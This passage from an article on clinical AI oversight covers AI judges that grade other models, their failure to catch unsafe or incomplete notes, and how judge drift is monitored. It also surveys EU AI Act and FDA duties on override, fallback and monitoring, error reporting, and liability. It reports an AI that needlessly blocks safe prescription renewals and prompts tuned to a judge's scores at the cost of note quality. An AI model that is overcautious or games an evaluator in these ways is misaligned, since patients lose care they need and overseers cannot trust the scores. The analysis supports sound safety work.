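| Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The engineers' first three redesigns barely changed the median. Nearly all of the improvement came with newer language models, which suggests that a vendor's update can matter more than anything the hospital or developer does. The update helped this time, but only a test like this one would show whether the next one does too.

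Clinicians using Hyperscribe also sent 107 comments over about three months. The share reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while the share of positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. One clinician complained that the software had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Such complaints became much rarer after the team rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and changed the speech-recognition provider. But comments are a weak measure of the error rate, because users choose when to send them and may stop reporting a fault they have got used to.

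The study measured the quality of notes, clinicians' feedback, speed and cost, but not patient outcomes. Its lead author works for Canvas Medical. The rubrics took 919 hours of clinicians' time, including training. Testing each new version cost about $3,600 in computing, which makes frequent testing affordable once the rubrics exist. But the team used the same 823 cases for all seven versions, and a test becomes less independent each time its results guide the next revision. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of cases that developers never see.

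### When an automated judge becomes part of care

Clinicians can't read every output, so developers increasingly use an AI judge, a second model that grades the first model's output against written criteria. Under Doctronic's plan, an AI judge reviews every patient conversation. A judge that only reports scores is a measuring tool. But if it also blocks answers, selects which cases a physician sees, or determines which version of a system goes live, its mistakes can harm patients.

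Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of software that writes a visit note but leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't mention follow-up advice, the note passes. If the developers then keep whichever prompt scores highest, they may choose one that leaves out such advice more often, which would make the notes worse even as the judge's scores rose.

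Automated judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling the judges to check completeness did not solve this, but performance partly recovered when the software checked every fact in the conversation against the note. In a study of a system for children's doctors, judges asked to pass or fail answers passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

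An automated judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that misses all five and wrongly rejects five good ones still agrees with clinicians on 90. A buyer should therefore ask how many of the unsafe outputs the judge caught.

### Reviewing what the judge accepts and rejects

Suppose a judge screens 10,000 renewals, ten of which are harmful, and blocks eight of the harmful ones along with 200 safe ones. If physicians review only the blocked renewals, they will see that the judge catches dangerous renewals and is often too strict, but they will never see the two harmful ones it accepted. If they review only the accepted renewals, they will not learn that 200 patients may have waited for their medicine needlessly. Utah knows that its AI is overcautious only because physicians also assessed the cases it referred.

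Random sampling of the accepted renewals is necessary but slow to find harmful ones. With two harmful renewals left among 9,792, a sample of 250 would miss both about 95% of the time. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend adding a separate sample of high-risk cases and hiding the judge's verdict from the reviewers, who might otherwise defer to it.

The judge can change too, for example when its vendor updates the underlying model. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Those figures alone could suggest that the notes had become much worse.

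A hospital can tell the two kinds of change apart by keeping a fixed set of outputs that clinicians have already graded and having the judge rescore them from time to time. Those outputs never change, so a clear shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. Clinicians also need to grade a sample of new outputs.

| Judge's scores on the old outputs | Clinicians' grades on new outputs | Likely cause |
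|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | The judge changed |
| Steady | Worse | The system or its patients changed |
| Changed | Worse | Both may have changed |

In the second case, the judge may keep giving new outputs high scores because it misses the new errors. A cumulative sum chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge, like the one for recall rates in breast screening, could detect this sooner than occasional inspection. These recommendations are sensible, but Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that they are mostly untested.

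Switching off a faulty judge can remove a safeguard, so the advice is to verify the fallback before release. If physicians had to replace a judge that screened 10,000 renewals a month, at two minutes each, the work would take 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time physicians. A company without those physicians would have to pause renewals. Pausing is safer than letting the AI continue unchecked, provided patients learn of the pause before their tablets run out and know that a pharmacist may be able to give them an emergency supply.

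## Legal duties to provide override and fallback

Utah's agreement with Doctronic binds one company in one state. For most clinical AI, the main rules on override and fallback come from the European Union's AI Act and US medical-device law. Under the AI Act, makers and hospitals both have duties, but the central ones don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. US law already applies, but it mainly regulates makers, and much of what the FDA has published about monitoring AI is advice.

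### What the AI Act requires of makers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical AI product is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that helps diagnose or treat patients.

Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in a particular case, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An X-ray program can simply stop, but according to the FDA's advice on closed-loop devices, an insulin pump may need to keep delivering a preset dose.

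The article also requires makers to enable overseers to interpret the output and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since faulty advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. A maker could meet this requirement without showing how often people catch the system's errors.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must perform consistently throughout its life, and the maker must state its accuracy in the instructions. If the system keeps learning after sale, the maker must limit the risk that the system's biased output will distort the data it uses later. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults, including faults in its surroundings. Makers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

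The word "may" makes a backup plan one permitted method, not a universal requirement. Such a plan also concerns the product, not the hospital's staff. A maker could install a backup server, and the hospital could still have too few radiologists to read the images if both servers failed.

### What the AI Act requires of hospitals

A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer", and Article 26 sets out its duties. It must use and monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that punished doctors for reasonable overrides would struggle to show that it had given them the necessary authority.

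Article 26 also contains the Act's clearest rule on when to stop using a system. If a hospital has reason to think a system poses a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the maker and the authorities. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, give the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

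### The postponement to August 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed these duties. For AI in medical devices, the start date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or border control, it moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These systems include software for sorting emergency patients, so some medical products may face the December 2027 date.

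Products already on the market when the rules take effect are largely exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly. Hospitals could therefore use exempt tools for years after 2028.

The rules may also change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate revision of device law under which, according to Osborne Clarke, the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. Device makers wanted to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone, and MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption while medical devices did not.

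EU device law still requires makers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, hospitals already have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty is weaker than the one in the original text, which required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### FDA change-control plans

In the United States, a maker that significantly changes a device normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, the law has allowed makers to get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

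For example, a plan might let a company release a version of its X-ray program retrained on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set. Plans are optional, but a company that has one must seek a new review for any significant change outside it. The AI Act similarly allows planned changes to systems that keep learning.

A change-control plan covers changes to the AI product, whereas the upgrade in Aberdeen was to the X-ray machines. A plan could have let the maker release a correction sooner, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

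### FDA policy on monitoring

Binding rules require makers of medical devices to investigate complaints and report serious injuries, and allow the FDA to order studies of certain devices after sale. The agency's policy on tracking the accuracy of AI is much less firm. In a January 2025 draft guidance, it suggested that makers describe their plans for monitoring performance in applications to sell AI devices. In September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to detect and respond to changes in performance. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that this request set no new expectations.

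The FDA followed with a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and its 26 questions cover monitoring after sale and AI agents, among other subjects (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). In it, the FDA considers ranking risk on two scales, which are how strongly the software directs the user or acts on its own and how much harm a wrong output could do (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper*, 2026). On these scales, a program that renews prescriptions by itself would rank higher than one that suggests wording for a letter.

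None of these documents requires a maker to measure an AI device's accuracy after sale. The agency can require this for a particular product, but a hospital can't assume that it has.

### Software that the FDA does not review

Some decision-support software is not legally a medical device. Under a 2016 law, it has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
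- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general information such as guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for its advice independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion could qualify, but one that reads mammograms could not. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

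Under the fourth condition, the clinician's review is a reason for not requiring government review. That is a weak basis for an exemption if clinicians often accept wrong advice, as they did in the experiments with deliberate errors. Clinicians who are able to check a recommendation may also not have time to do it.

Another gap is that current AI transcription tools, which write notes, are not regulated as devices in the United States, so other parties have to ensure that they are safe, as Gerke et al. (2025) explain in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*. No national policy guides the development and use of AI outside device law, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026).

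### One scanner upgrade under both systems

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to flag lung nodules on 1,000 CT scans a month, 50 of which show a nodule that needs treatment or follow-up. After a scanner upgrade, the program's sensitivity falls from 92% to 80%, so it misses ten of these patients a month instead of four. If its specificity stays at 90%, the number of flagged scans falls only from 141 to 135 a month, well within normal variation.

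| | EU, once Article 26 applies | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must notice | The maker, through surveillance after sale, and the hospital, by monitoring as instructed | The maker must investigate complaints, but device law does not require the hospital to measure accuracy |
| Who may stop it | The overseer can reject any result, and the hospital must suspend the program if it has reason to suspect a risk | The hospital can stop at any time, and the FDA can order a recall if serious harm is likely |
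| Who must report | The hospital reports the risk to the maker and authorities, and the maker reports serious incidents | The hospital reports deaths and serious injuries, and the maker also reports dangerous malfunctions |

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital's duty to notice a fall in the program's accuracy depends heavily on the maker's instructions. A hospital breaks the law if the instructions require it to compare the program's results with confirmed diagnoses after every scanner upgrade and it fails to do so. But if they only recommend watching the number of cases the program flags, the hospital could follow them exactly and still miss the fall. Until Article 26 applies, the hospital's duties depend mostly on national law.

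Suppose the program and the radiologist both miss a woman's nodule in the American hospital, and the delayed diagnosis seriously injures her. Once the hospital learns that the program may have contributed, it must tell the maker within ten working days, and also the FDA if she dies. The maker generally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. If the hospital discovers the fault before anyone is seriously hurt, its own report is voluntary.

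These deadlines don't help if nobody connects the injury with the program. The woman's cancer may be found a year after the scan, and her doctors may conclude only that a radiologist overlooked a nodule. EU device law has the same weakness, although its usual deadline for makers is shorter, at 15 days. A legal duty to test the program after each upgrade would protect more patients than a shorter deadline for reporting injuries.

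Neither the AI Act nor US device law requires the hospital to keep enough radiologists to work without the program. American hospitals must have a plan to keep operating when systems that hold patient data fail. That rule concerns access to data, so a hospital could comply with it and still be unable to read all its scans on time.

### Evidence on practice

Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan. The figure appears to come from a 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine* by Muralidharan and colleagues, who examined public FDA documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 9.0% of them included a prospective study for surveillance after sale. That is narrower than a surveillance plan, because a maker can monitor complaints or accuracy without running a study. Public summaries also leave out much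 of what a maker gives the FDA, and they don't cover monitoring by hospitals. The figure is good evidence that makers rarely disclose such studies, but it does not show that 91% of devices go unmonitored.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil does not name the review or give its criteria for selecting studies, which makes the finding hard to check.

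This evidence does not fully support the article's title. A study may omit oversight that exists, particularly if its subject is accuracy. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and reported everything, finding no formal oversight among them would be consistent with its presence in up to about 22% of deployments (at the 95% confidence level). Some hospitals do have oversight. Michigan had a committee that could pause the Epic alerts, and San Diego checks COMPOSER's accuracy every two weeks.

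In a study for the European Commission, cited by Dennstädt and colleagues, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the AI Act, and many worried about cost and paperwork. The study measured confidence, not compliance, but it suggests that European hospitals will need much of the extra time.

### Reporting errors to ECRI

In 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about medical technology since 1972, to cover AI errors. Clinicians and hospitals can report wrong output or unsafe behaviour confidentially and for free, even if someone caught the mistake before it reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

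The network accepts reports about software that is not a medical device. This fills a gap, because American makers of AI note-taking tools have no duty under device law to report errors. Those tools were the type of AI that respondents encountered most often (37%) in ECRI's survey of safety and quality leaders.

Reporting to ECRI is voluntary and doesn't replace the reports that the law requires. Reports to ECRI also can't show how common errors are. If ECRI receives 40 reports about one product and ten about another, the first may be less accurate, or it may have more users or more careful ones. The network is most useful for finding a fault that several hospitals have each seen once. It will miss failures that nobody recognises.

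### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Liability affects whether clinicians feel free to override AI, and whether makers and hospitals have a reason to prevent errors. In late 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, set out a liability framework. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the technology's design and use is outside their control. The framework also targets contract clauses that make customers cover the vendor's legal costs, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

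In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. The AMA wants organisations that require staff to use a particular product to be responsible for any harmful errors that result. These proposals are not law, and they come from a group with an obvious interest in the outcome.

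Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how clinical AI performs, because hospitals often can't see how the systems work. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes new monitoring requirements that ignore how risky a product is.

An Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death named the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, a vendor could limit its liability with a similar licence term, even if doctors had no practical way to spot the software's mistakes.

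The AMA is right that a doctor should not be liable for an error she could not have detected, such as a recommendation that was wrong because test results never reached the software. But complete immunity would go too far, because it would also protect a doctor who ignored an obvious mistake. In the CT example, a court could ask whether the radiologist should have seen the nodule on the scan, whether the hospital tested the program after the upgrade, and whether the maker had warned that an upgrade could affect it. More than one of these parties might have to pay damages.

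The EU's revised product-liability rules, which cover software, will soon give patients a stronger claim against makers of products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A patient will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. If a program's sensitivity fell after a scanner upgrade, the patient may need software versions, logs and accuracy figures from before and after the change.
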